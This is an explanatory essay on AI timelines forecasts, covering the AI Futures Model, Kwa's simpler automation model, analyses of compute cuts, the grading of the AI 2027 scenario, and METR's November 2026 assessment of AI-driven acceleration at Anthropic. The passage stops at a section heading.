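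METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI labour was already important in late 2026, but the size of the effect is uncertain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the company's progress had sped up by anything from 1.3x to 3x. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli argues that additional experiment compute caused much of the acceleration. If so, the assumption that compute limits research would be closer to the truth.

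### Faster progress without faster compute growth

Time horizons have also grown faster than the model predicts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. If growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, a fall in the doubling time from 196 days to 89 would require compute growth to have risen from 4x to about 21x a year.

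OpenAI's compute growth did not slow between 2023 and 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that the company had 0.2 GW of computing capacity in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. That is growth of about 3x a year, or about 4x after allowing for more efficient chips.

Some of the acceleration may come from how METR measured it. When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimates fell for versions of GPT-4 and rose for newer models such as GPT-5. People had attempted only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, so METR estimated how long the others would take. But the old tasks also gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, so the new tasks cannot explain most of the acceleration.

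The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently doubled about every 3.5 months, and that the Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. It attributes the speedup to reinforcement learning, which developers could expand quickly because it had previously used very little of their compute. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven made time horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied. Developers therefore gained about two extra years of progress without increasing compute any faster than before.

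The essay concludes that AI capabilities depend less on compute than forecasters had believed. This has been true since 2024, but it may not last. Once reinforcement learning uses a large share of a developer's compute, that amount can grow only as fast as the total. The essay predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. If so, the gain from reinforcement learning would bring every milestone forward by about two years, and Whitfill and colleagues' relationship could apply again afterwards. If developers keep finding new methods that need little compute, the delays Whitfill and colleagues forecast are too long.

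Early data on the stricter 80% horizon gave some support to the idea of a one-time gain. Commenters on the essay pointed out that this horizon had risen rapidly with the first reasoning models but seemed to return to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3. Later evidence is harder to interpret. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure.

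### A developer with a tenth of the compute

A 2026 analysis uses a modified version of the AI Futures Model to examine a sudden cut in compute, allowing for research done by AI. It compares two cases. In the first, a developer's compute and human workforce stop growing when the developer reaches a certain level of capability. In the second, the developer also loses 90% of its compute at that moment, and cuts the compute for experiments, AI researchers and final training runs by the same proportion.

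With a tenth of the compute, the developer takes about six times as long to reach the next milestone (80% confidence interval 3.5 to 8 times).

Most models multiply all the training compute a developer has ever used by its current algorithmic efficiency. That works badly for a sudden cut. If the forecaster divides the accumulated total by ten, the developer in effect loses its best model, although it still has the weights. If the forecaster leaves the total alone, every new algorithm improves training that finished years ago, at no cost. The analysis instead applies each algorithm only to the compute that the developer uses from then on:

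yearly addition to effective compute = training compute used that year × current algorithmic efficiency

At first, progress therefore falls to a tenth of its previous speed. It then partly recovers, because better algorithms make each new unit of training compute more valuable. Eventually, effective compute grows at the same rate as algorithmic efficiency, but both grow more slowly than without the cut.

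The lasting slowdown, N, depends on how much the cut reduces research effort and on β, which measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If research effort falls by a factor of r, then:

N = r^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

The AI Futures Model's developers estimate, partly from interviews and surveys, that ten times the experiment compute produces about 2.5 times the research effort. With r = 2.5 and β = 1, progress slows by a factor of 5. This is larger than the loss of research effort alone because a developer with less training compute needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, twice as good in this example, and better algorithms are harder to find. The slowdown would be a factor of 2.5 if ideas never became harder to find, and would approach 10 if they became harder to find extremely quickly.

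The result depends little on when the cut happens. At the developers' median settings, the slowdown ranges from about 5.2 to 6 times across levels of capability. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of algorithmic progress. The next largest source is the effect of experiment compute on research, for which the main evidence is a poll of AI researchers.

The analysis also treats all AI progress as one continuous training run. Real developers sometimes start from scratch, which would take much longer with a tenth of the compute, so the true slowdown may be somewhat larger. The formula assumes that each proportional cut in compute has the same effect on research across the whole tenfold range, which may not be true today.

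These results are not directly comparable with Whitfill and colleagues' delays, which come from slower growth in compute rather than a smaller stock of it. In their model, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute would stay about 20 months behind if both developers' compute grew 4x a year. If neither developer's compute grew, neither would progress under the model's long-run equation. In the 2026 analysis, both would still advance, because better algorithms also allow the same chips to provide more AI research labour.

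The AI Futures Model can also simulate compute that stops growing but doesn't shrink. With one developer's settings, it normally predicts an Automated Coder in 2030. This is an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. The predicted date moves to 2039 if training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027, but only to March 2031 if they stop growing at the start of 2029.

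Timing matters so much because the developer keeps its existing chips, and the lack of new ones slows algorithmic progress only gradually. By 2029, the developer is also close to building an Automated Coder. The later stop has a larger effect after that milestone, with superintelligence arriving about four years after the Automated Coder instead of 1.3.

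## How does the AI Futures Model work, and does a simpler model agree?

The AI Futures Model, which AI Futures Project released in December 2025, simulates a leading AI company from the present until AI far surpasses people. It has 33 parameters. The developers give each important one a range of values, then run the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges, which produces a spread of dates.

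The model tracks five milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI matches the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, so the company no longer needs human researchers |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | AI's lead over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one |
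| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI equals or beats the leading human experts at almost any cognitive task |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first three concern AI research, which the model simulates directly. The developers convert research ability into general ability only very roughly, so the dates for the last two are less reliable.

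### The loop behind every stage

The same loop runs throughout the simulation:

1. The forecaster supplies projections of the company's compute and human staff. Fixed shares of the compute go to training, experiments and running AI coders.
2. Coding labour and experiment compute determine experiment throughput, X, which is how much experimental work the company gets done.
3. Multiplying X by research taste, T, gives research effort. Taste measures how much the company learns from an average experiment, which depends on how well researchers choose and interpret it.
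4. Research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, S, through an idea production function: dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X. A higher β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly.
5. Effective compute, E, is training compute multiplied by S. As E rises, AI gets better at coding and develops better taste, which raises X and T.

The team's earlier forecast for *AI 2027* in effect left out β. In that forecast, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, algorithmic efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. With β included, the faster growth fades unless AI keeps getting more helpful.

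The fixed shares in the first step are a simplification, since a real company could move compute to wherever it helped most. The developers considered letting the simulated company do this but found it hard to define the best choice. If the goal were to have the best possible model at the end of the year, for example, the company would use all its compute for experiments and then switch all of it to training.

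### Stage 1: automating coding

The model treats coding as a large set of tasks, some much harder for AI than others. As effective compute grows, the share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped logistic curve. An ordinary logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it. The developers expect AI to eventually do every coding task, so they set the curve's upper limit at 105%. The curve then crosses 100% where an ordinary one would be at about 95%.

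AI does a newly automated task at some initial efficiency, which improves as effective compute grows. The company divides its programmers and AI coders among the tasks in the most productive way. If G is the total human and AI labour on a task, then:

coding labour = (average of G^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2

This is the constant elasticity of substitution form, with an elasticity of one third. Extra work on one task does little to make up for missing work on another, so the tasks that AI can't do limit how much work on the others can add.

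Two further steps reduce the effect on research. First, coding speed rises only with about the square root of coding labour, because people and AIs working in parallel get in each other's way. Second, faster coding still leaves the company waiting for experiments to run, so the model combines coding speed and experiment compute as mild complements (ρ of about −0.155).

At the end of 2025, the developers estimated that AI helped as much as having 1.8 times as many software engineers. By the square-root rule, this made coding about 1.3 times as fast. With Lifland's settings, algorithmic research as a whole was only 1.1 times as fast.

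This first stage ends when AI can do all the coding. It goes faster if effective compute grows quickly or if the hardest coding tasks are not much harder than the rest. A shortage of experiment compute slows it by reducing the benefit of each coding improvement, but the developers are very unsure by how much. Their 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2x to 201x.

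### Stage 2: automating research taste

Even when AI does all the coding, the company still needs people to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. The model assumes that researchers' skill at this, or taste, follows a lognormal distribution, in which each step up the scale multiplies the value of an experiment by the same factor. In the December version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile learned 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher.

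Because research effort is taste multiplied by throughput, raising everyone from median to top taste would multiply research effort by 3.7. Achieving the same gain by increasing experiment compute would take roughly 27 times as much compute, since a tenfold increase multiplies research effort by only 2.5.

The AI's research taste improves as a power law in effective compute. Researchers with worse taste than the AI rely on its judgement instead of their own, and the company's taste is the average across all its researchers. Suppose four researchers have taste of 0.5, 1, 1 and 2, an average of 1.125. An AI with taste of 1 helps only the weakest researcher and raises the average to 1.25. An AI with taste of 4 replaces everyone's judgement and raises the average to 4. As the AI improves, research therefore speeds up slowly at first and then quickly.

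Average research taste may be the wrong measure, because a few of the best researchers can set the direction for a whole company. Their taste would then matter more than their share of the headcount suggests. The developers agree that giving them more weight could be more realistic but say that modelling it properly would be complicated.

The length of this stage depends on how good AI's taste already is when coding becomes automatic, and how fast it improves. With Kokotajlo's December settings, AI matches the median researcher's taste at about the time it makes coding ten times as fast. The developers estimated the rate of improvement indirectly, from how quickly AI had moved from mediocre to excellent human performance on other measures. Better evidence is starting to appear. AI Futures Project reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans'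 research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Partly because of this work, Lifland raised the parameter for how fast taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and the advantage of top researchers from 3.7x to 4x.

### Stage 3: after full automation

After a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives, more coding labour helps less and less because experiment compute is scarce, so further acceleration depends mainly on research taste. The developers ask whether better taste alone could keep speeding up progress, without any more compute or coding labour. They call this possibility a taste-only singularity.

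Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If m is greater than β, taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find, and progress accelerates. Each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before.

At Lifland's median settings in December 2025, β was about 1.27 times m, so each doubling took about 20% longer than the last and there was no taste-only singularity. But the settings are very uncertain, and doublings became faster in 38% of simulations. In 17%, each doubling took at most 70% as long as the one before, which is at least as fast as the *AI 2027* forecast.

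Progress can still accelerate in the other simulations, because compute keeps growing and better coding still helps a little. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance in under three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds better hardware. The model also caps taste, so progress eventually slows.

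This stage has the least evidence behind it. The model assumes that each standard deviation of taste multiplies what a researcher gets from an experiment by the same amount, which matters a great deal far above the human range. By the model's definitions, a Superintelligent AI Researcher would be about nine standard deviations above the median researcher and, before allowing for the upper limit, would get about 50 times as much from each experiment. The developers' evidence for the constant multiple is a survey with 12 responses, which covers only the human range. Kokotajlo trusts the model less for this stage than for the date of an Automated Coder.

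### A compute supply that slows down

One input to the model is the company's future compute, which grows more slowly over time. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expect slower growth in training compute and staff to delay progress, before any acceleration from AI. Thomas Kwa approximated the later part of the compute series for a smaller model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa assumed that compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029, and that annual growth then falls steadily from 2x in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058.

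| Year | Growth in compute per year |
|---|---|
| Until 2029 | 2.6x |
| 2030 | 2x |
| 2035 | 1.87x |
| 2040 | 1.73x |
| 2050 | 1.46x |
| 2058 | 1.25x |

On this path, compute grows about 28x in the five years from the start of 2030, compared with 119x if growth had stayed at 2.6x a year. The path is still fairly optimistic, because growth in Kwa's series doesn't fall to about 1.5x a year until the late 2040s. Better chips alone would provide that much growth if companies stopped increasing their spending.

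Compute growth slows over time in the model, so the later an Automated Coder arrives, the longer superintelligence takes to follow. One of the developers tested this by delaying the Automated Coder to about the start of 2040 in two different ways. Superintelligence followed about 4.2 years later in both cases, compared with 2.7 years in a run where the Automated Coder arrived earlier. AI Futures Project adds that slow growth widens the range of late dates, because the same uncertainty about how much progress is needed translates into more years.

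The developers did not update the compute and staff series between December 2025 and August 2026. By then Halstead expected more AI investment than the series assumed, which would make the predicted dates earlier.

### How much effective compute does an Automated Coder need?

The model also needs an estimate of the effective compute at which AI can do all the coding. Cotra and Davidson based similar estimates partly on comparisons with brains. The AI Futures Project originally based its estimate on METR's time horizons, and in August 2026 it added coding uplift and revenue.

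The developers work out how the time horizon has risen with effective compute, then extend that relationship to the horizon an Automated Coder would need. They use the stricter 80% horizon. In December, Lifland thought an Automated Coder would need a horizon of 125 years of human work, while Kokotajlo chose a much lower figure.

The requirement matters less if each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Suppose AI has a 30-minute horizon, effective compute grows steadily, and the first doubling takes 5.5 months (Lifland's median in December).

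| Horizon needed | Every doubling takes 5.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of work | 6.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 125 years of work | 8.7 years | 4 years |
| Infinite | Never | 4.6 years |

In the right-hand column, the horizon becomes infinite after a finite time. Kokotajlo defends this by imagining a long project on which AI starts ahead of a person but improves its work more slowly. AI's horizon is the time at which the person catches up. Suppose AI starts 10 points ahead and the person gains 1 point an hour. The person catches up after 20 hours if AI gains 0.5 points an hour, and after 100 hours if it gains 0.9. If AI gains 1 or more, the person never catches up.

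A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's post objected that any finite system has a finite horizon. Chess engines are far better than people but cannot solve infinitely long puzzles. They suggested that AI could replace programmers at a horizon of perhaps a month, while the horizon kept growing exponentially. Kokotajlo called that view reasonable, and the model allows it. The disagreement is partly about what a very long horizon means, and METR's current tasks are far too short to settle it.

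**Coding uplift** is how much faster AI makes a company's programmers. It is easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would bring than what time horizon it would have. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain the idea with a simple version that needs only three numbers and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. They subtract one to leave only the extra output, since an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference.

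Kokotajlo's median estimates put uplift at 2x in August 2026 and at 20x for an Automated Coder, with uplift minus one doubling every five months. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂(19)), or about 21 months.

| Date | Uplift minus one | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 1 | 2x |
| January 2027 | 2 | 3x |
| June 2027 | 4 | 5x |
| November 2027 | 8 | 9x |
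| April 2028 | 16 | 17x |
| May 2028 | 19 | 20x |

All three numbers involve judgement. Estimates of current uplift range from 1.04x, the low end of a METR study, to the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026. METR thinks its study underestimated uplift because programmers who expected the most help from AI were less likely to take part.

The doubling time is based mostly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to 3.5 months because the later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthens it further, to five months, partly in deference to other forecasters.

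If employees always overstate AI's extra output by the same proportion, the doubling time is unaffected. But the two surveys' figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

The full model gives 32x at its median settings. Lifland and colleagues lower this to 20x because the model leaves out the possibility that AI does some coding tasks less efficiently than people. Using 32x would delay the date by only three and a half months.

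A reader raised a more basic objection in a comment to AI Futures Project. An AI could make programmers 20 times as fast and still produce nothing without them, if they do some essential part of the work, so a company would not choose the AI over its programmers. The simple version does not account for this. The full model avoids the problem by requiring AI to do every coding task, but it reaches that point by assuming that the automation curve crosses 100%.

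In the full model, the forecaster enters today's uplift and how fast it is growing. The model uses these to fit the automation curve, then finds the effective compute at which AI can do all the coding. Uplift grows roughly exponentially at first and faster towards the end, as the last human tasks disappear. Halstead also says this growth might slow if AI's honesty and judgement improve more slowly than its technical skill, because people will have to keep checking its work.

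**Revenue.** The third method relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the score. For example, if the developer's revenue is $50 billion and an Automated Coder would correspond to revenue of $500 billion, the score has to rise by 15 points. That would take about a year at the August 2026 rate of about 15 points a year.

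Tying revenue to capability instead of the calendar lets the forecast respond to a slowdown in data centre construction, or to AI that speeds up research. But revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much compute a company sets aside for customers. The developers expect revenue growth to slow, so they use 5x to 7x a year as the current rate even though Anthropic's revenue had grown 10x a year for several years. They also have to guess how much revenue corresponds to an Automated Coder.

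Each forecaster weights the three methods differently, but all give the most weight to uplift. For Kokotajlo, the three methods gave almost the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate forecasts would be, because the same person chose the parameters for each method and all three use the same projections of compute and staff. The developers tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting the uplift values.

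Their overall medians for an Automated Coder still ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected even a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 because of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### Better algorithms need new training runs

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model applied each new algorithm to all past training, as most forecasting models do. It now simulates the training of the leading AI system, so a new algorithm improves only the training that comes after it.

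Suppose a company's AI has 100 units of effective compute, and training adds another 100 units a year. Researchers then find a way to make training ten times as efficient. In the old version of the model, the AI jumps to 1,000 units immediately. In the new version, training adds 1,000 units a year, so the AI reaches 1,000 units after about 11 months. The company doesn't get the full benefit of a better AI researcher until then.

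The change matters most after AI takes over research, when algorithms might improve severalfold within weeks. It makes very fast transitions to superintelligence less likely, though the AI Futures Project describes the overall slowdown as modest. The model had lacked this delay since its release, and Halstead suspects it still lacks others. Halstead therefore assumes a 25% chance that the transition from an Automated Coder to TED-AI takes at least six months, whatever the model predicts.

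The August version also removes an assumption that affected earlier dates. When fitting the time-horizon trend, the developers had assumed that AI was not yet speeding up research. As this became less true, the model underestimated how much effective compute had gone into recent progress, and so how much more an Automated Coder would need. The developers also clarified that their forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

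### A model with eight parameters

Kwa wanted a model that was easier to understand and did not use time horizons. In the AI Futures Model, changing only the assumption about whether horizon doublings get easier could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built the alternative in about 15 hours, using two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v × (ln(C × S) − ln E₅₀)))

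The first equation is an idea production function. L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, S is algorithmic efficiency, and f is the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ measure how much adding labour and compute helps. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so if AI does 75% of all tasks, each remaining task gets four times as many people. The model assumes AI finishes its own tasks so quickly that nobody waits for them.

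The second equation is a logistic curve. E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v measures how quickly automation rises after that. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 73% takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute.

METR gives these inputs, which Kwa calls educated guesses based on other models and conversations.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency, January 2026 | 5x a year |
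| Share of tasks automated, January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the exponents, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total of the exponents, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | Double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then more slowly |

Kwa deliberately made three assumptions that favour later dates: AI never automates 100% of the work, extra work on one task cannot replace any work on another, and capability does not accelerate in the way the AI Futures Model allows time horizons to.

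Even so, the median date for 99% automation is 2032, given as late 2032 in one part of the note and mid-2032 in another. In most simulations, research output also grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035.

### A worked example

A calculation with the midpoints of Kwa's ranges gives a similar date. AI can do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, and 1/v is 2.85. Algorithmic efficiency grows 5x a year and compute 2.6x, so effective compute grows 13x a year. The calculation assumes for now that this pace never changes.

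The logistic curve is easiest to follow as odds, the share of tasks that AI can do divided by the share that it can't. The odds start at 37.5/62.5, or 0.6, and have to rise 165-fold to reach 99/1. Each year, effective compute grows 13x, which multiplies the odds by 13^(1/2.85), or about 2.46. At that rate, AI reaches 99% automation in 5.7 years, around September 2031. By then, effective compute has grown about two-million-fold.

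| January | Tasks automated | People per remaining task, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 37.5% | 1.6x |
| 2027 | 60% | 2.5x |
| 2028 | 78% | 4.6x |
| 2029 | 90% | 10x |
| 2030 | 96% | 23x |
| 2031 | 98% | 55x |
| 2032 | 99.3% | 134x |

In the complete model, automation speeds up progress by letting people concentrate on fewer tasks, and growth in staff and compute raises research output further. But ideas become harder to find as S rises, and compute and hiring grow more slowly after 2029. Solving the two equations with midpoint values gives 99% automation around the start of 2033. The slowdown in compute and hiring accounts for about a year of the delay from September 2031. The rest arises because the growing difficulty of finding ideas slightly outweighs the benefit of automation.

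Automation helps so little because Kwa gives labour a low weight (α is about 0.21 at the midpoints), so a hundredfold increase in labour raises research output only 2.6 times. In this model, compute grows almost a thousandfold from 2026 to 2035, which raises research output more than a hundredfold. Kwa's forecast therefore depends more on continued data centre construction than on AI speeding up its own development. Automation would matter far more with Cotra's equal weights on labour and compute.

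Kwa checked the speed of automation against rough estimates of recent progress. If AI could do at most 20% of the tasks at the start of 2025 and could do 37.5% a year later, the odds rose by a factor of at least 2.4, close to the 2.46 in the example. But both percentages are guesses, and one of the AI Futures Model's developers doubted that current measurements of uplift were any more precise than time horizons.

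Later evidence suggests a faster pace, at least at Anthropic. In July, Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents were speeding up the company's researchers by more than 2x, although others at METR disagree. On the path in the table, AI would by then help slightly less than doubling the research staff, and doubling the staff helps less than making every researcher twice as fast.

### Where the two models differ

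| Feature | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between tasks | Slight (ρ = −2) | None |
| Limit of automation | AI eventually does all the coding | AI approaches 100% but never reaches it |
| Research taste | A separate skill that can far exceed human levels | Not separate from other research work |
| Research labour and compute | Mild complements | Cobb-Douglas |
| Use of time horizons | One of three ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder | None |

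The slight substitution between tasks matters more than it might seem. Suppose AI can do an unlimited amount of its share of the tasks, and people concentrate on the rest.

| Share automated | Labour output with no substitution | Labour output with ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 1.6x | 2x |
| 75% | 4x | 8x |
| 90% | 10x | 32x |
| 99% | 100x | 1,000x |

The AI Futures Model's figures are lower in practice because its AI coders have limited compute and start out less efficient.

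The dates also depend on the upper limit of the automation curve. If the curve in the worked example had an upper limit of 105%, AI would do all the work after about four years, at the end of 2029. With Kwa's curve, AI would do less than 96% of the work by then, and people would still be slowing down the rest.

Only one of Kwa's simplifications, the Cobb-Douglas form, favours earlier dates. Kwa argues that this form hardly affects the results before 99% automation, because the ratio of labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100. After full automation the ratio could change far more, so Kwa's model is a poor guide to that period.

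Kwa doesn't use the simpler model for that purpose. It has no separate term for research taste, so it cannot represent AI researchers that choose far better experiments than any person. At the midpoint weights, going from 99% to 99.9% automation multiplies research output by only 1.6. In the AI Futures Model, improvements in taste could produce most of the acceleration at this stage.

The two models agree fairly well on when AI will take over most AI research. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model's median date for an Automated Coder was 2029 with Kokotajlo's settings and late 2030 with Lifland's. Kwa's date of 2032 is for a somewhat harder milestone, which covers research as well as coding, and rests on more cautious assumptions. The agreement shows that the forecast doesn't depend on time horizons or on most of the 33 parameters, but it doesn't confirm the inputs, because Kwa started from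 the AI Futures Model, copied its long-term compute slowdown and took many values from similar forecasts.

Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. One of the AI Futures Model's developers thought the simpler model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa replied that his overall view was less certain than the model's output. The simulations vary the parameters but always use the same two equations, so they leave out the possibility that the last tasks are much harder to automate than the first.

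## How have the forecasts of 2025 and 2026 compared with events?

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the easiest of the recent forecasts to check because it gives dated predictions for benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and how much AI helps researchers. Its authors have done most of the checking, and found that AI progressed more slowly than the scenario during 2025 but came closer to it in 2026. In November 2026, an outside assessment of Anthropic suggested that an important part of the scenario, AI speeding up AI research, was ahead of schedule.

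### The score for AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on the scenario, expressed each result as a pace. A pace of 100% means that a change took as long as the scenario predicted. If the scenario predicted that a benchmark score would take 12 months to rise by some amount and it took 18, the pace would be 67%.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that, overall, the measurable predictions in its AI 2027 scenario were coming true at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. It later raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August to between 70% and 90%. The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication, and would reach it later at any of these paces.

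| Grading | Pace | Superintelligence if that pace had held since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 65% | Mid-2029 |
| Second grading | 75% | End of 2028 |
| August 2026 | 70% to 90% | Spring 2028 to spring 2029 |

Assuming a constant pace is crude, because the dates would come earlier if AI speeds up research and later if compute grows more slowly.

*AI 2027* was most accurate on hardware and spending. Dean's forecasts of chip numbers and data centre spending were, if anything, slightly too low. Most of the events the scenario described in general terms also happened on time. Benchmark scores rose more slowly than forecast. The scenario had coding agents scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, in mid-2025, but GPT-5 scored about 75% that August. AI's help with research lagged further behind the forecast. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic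 progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026, but the estimate from the AI Futures Model, with Lifland's settings, was only 1.1 times as fast at the end of 2025.

The authors graded their own predictions and had to decide which to count and how much weight to give each. They also had to estimate some of the outcomes, including the research speed-up, which nobody measures directly. An average understates the importance of the speed-up prediction, because the scenario's rapid progress in 2027 depends on it.

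### How the dates moved

AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times since *AI 2027* came out. The first change came in December, when *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) announced a new model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The date moved in large part because the developers now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

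Every revision since then has moved the dates earlier. The table shows median dates for an Automated Coder and a later milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Forecast | Automated Coder (Kokotajlo) | Automated Coder (Lifland) | Superhuman AI Researcher | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | | Less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
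| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | | Faster growth in METR's time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Around the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) | New methods based on coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | | | 2027 (all the forecasters) | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Kokotajlo's dates for December and April come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland's from a news report, *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). These dates are overall judgements, which can differ from the model's output. In December, for example, the model alone gave late 2030 with Lifland's settings. The November forecast focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher. An Automated Coder should arrive first, so the forecast implies a date of 2027 or earlier for the Automated Coder as well.

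In December 2025, Kokotajlo's forecast date for an Automated Coder was about four years away. Eight months later, in August 2026, it was 15 months away. A forecaster who weighs evidence well should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, so three revisions in a row to earlier dates suggest that the December date was too late. This is weak evidence, because all three revisions responded to the same run of fast progress.

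### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had invited the researchers in while preparing to go public, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a fuller summary. METR's team, the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

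They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes scores for unreleased models. Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The recent rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

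The estimate depends on how METR analyses the scores, and other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, it gets only 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case a comparison with them would understate its progress. The best models also already get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks.

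METR guessed that AI had caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but was substantially uncertain. It was more confident that training compute had not started growing faster. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

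Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot verify this.

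METR accepts no payment for such work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. These disclosures make the assessment more credible, but it is still one group's judgement of one company.

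Anthropic's own statements suggest the same. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", defined as capabilities improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

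### Why the AI Futures Model gave this such low odds

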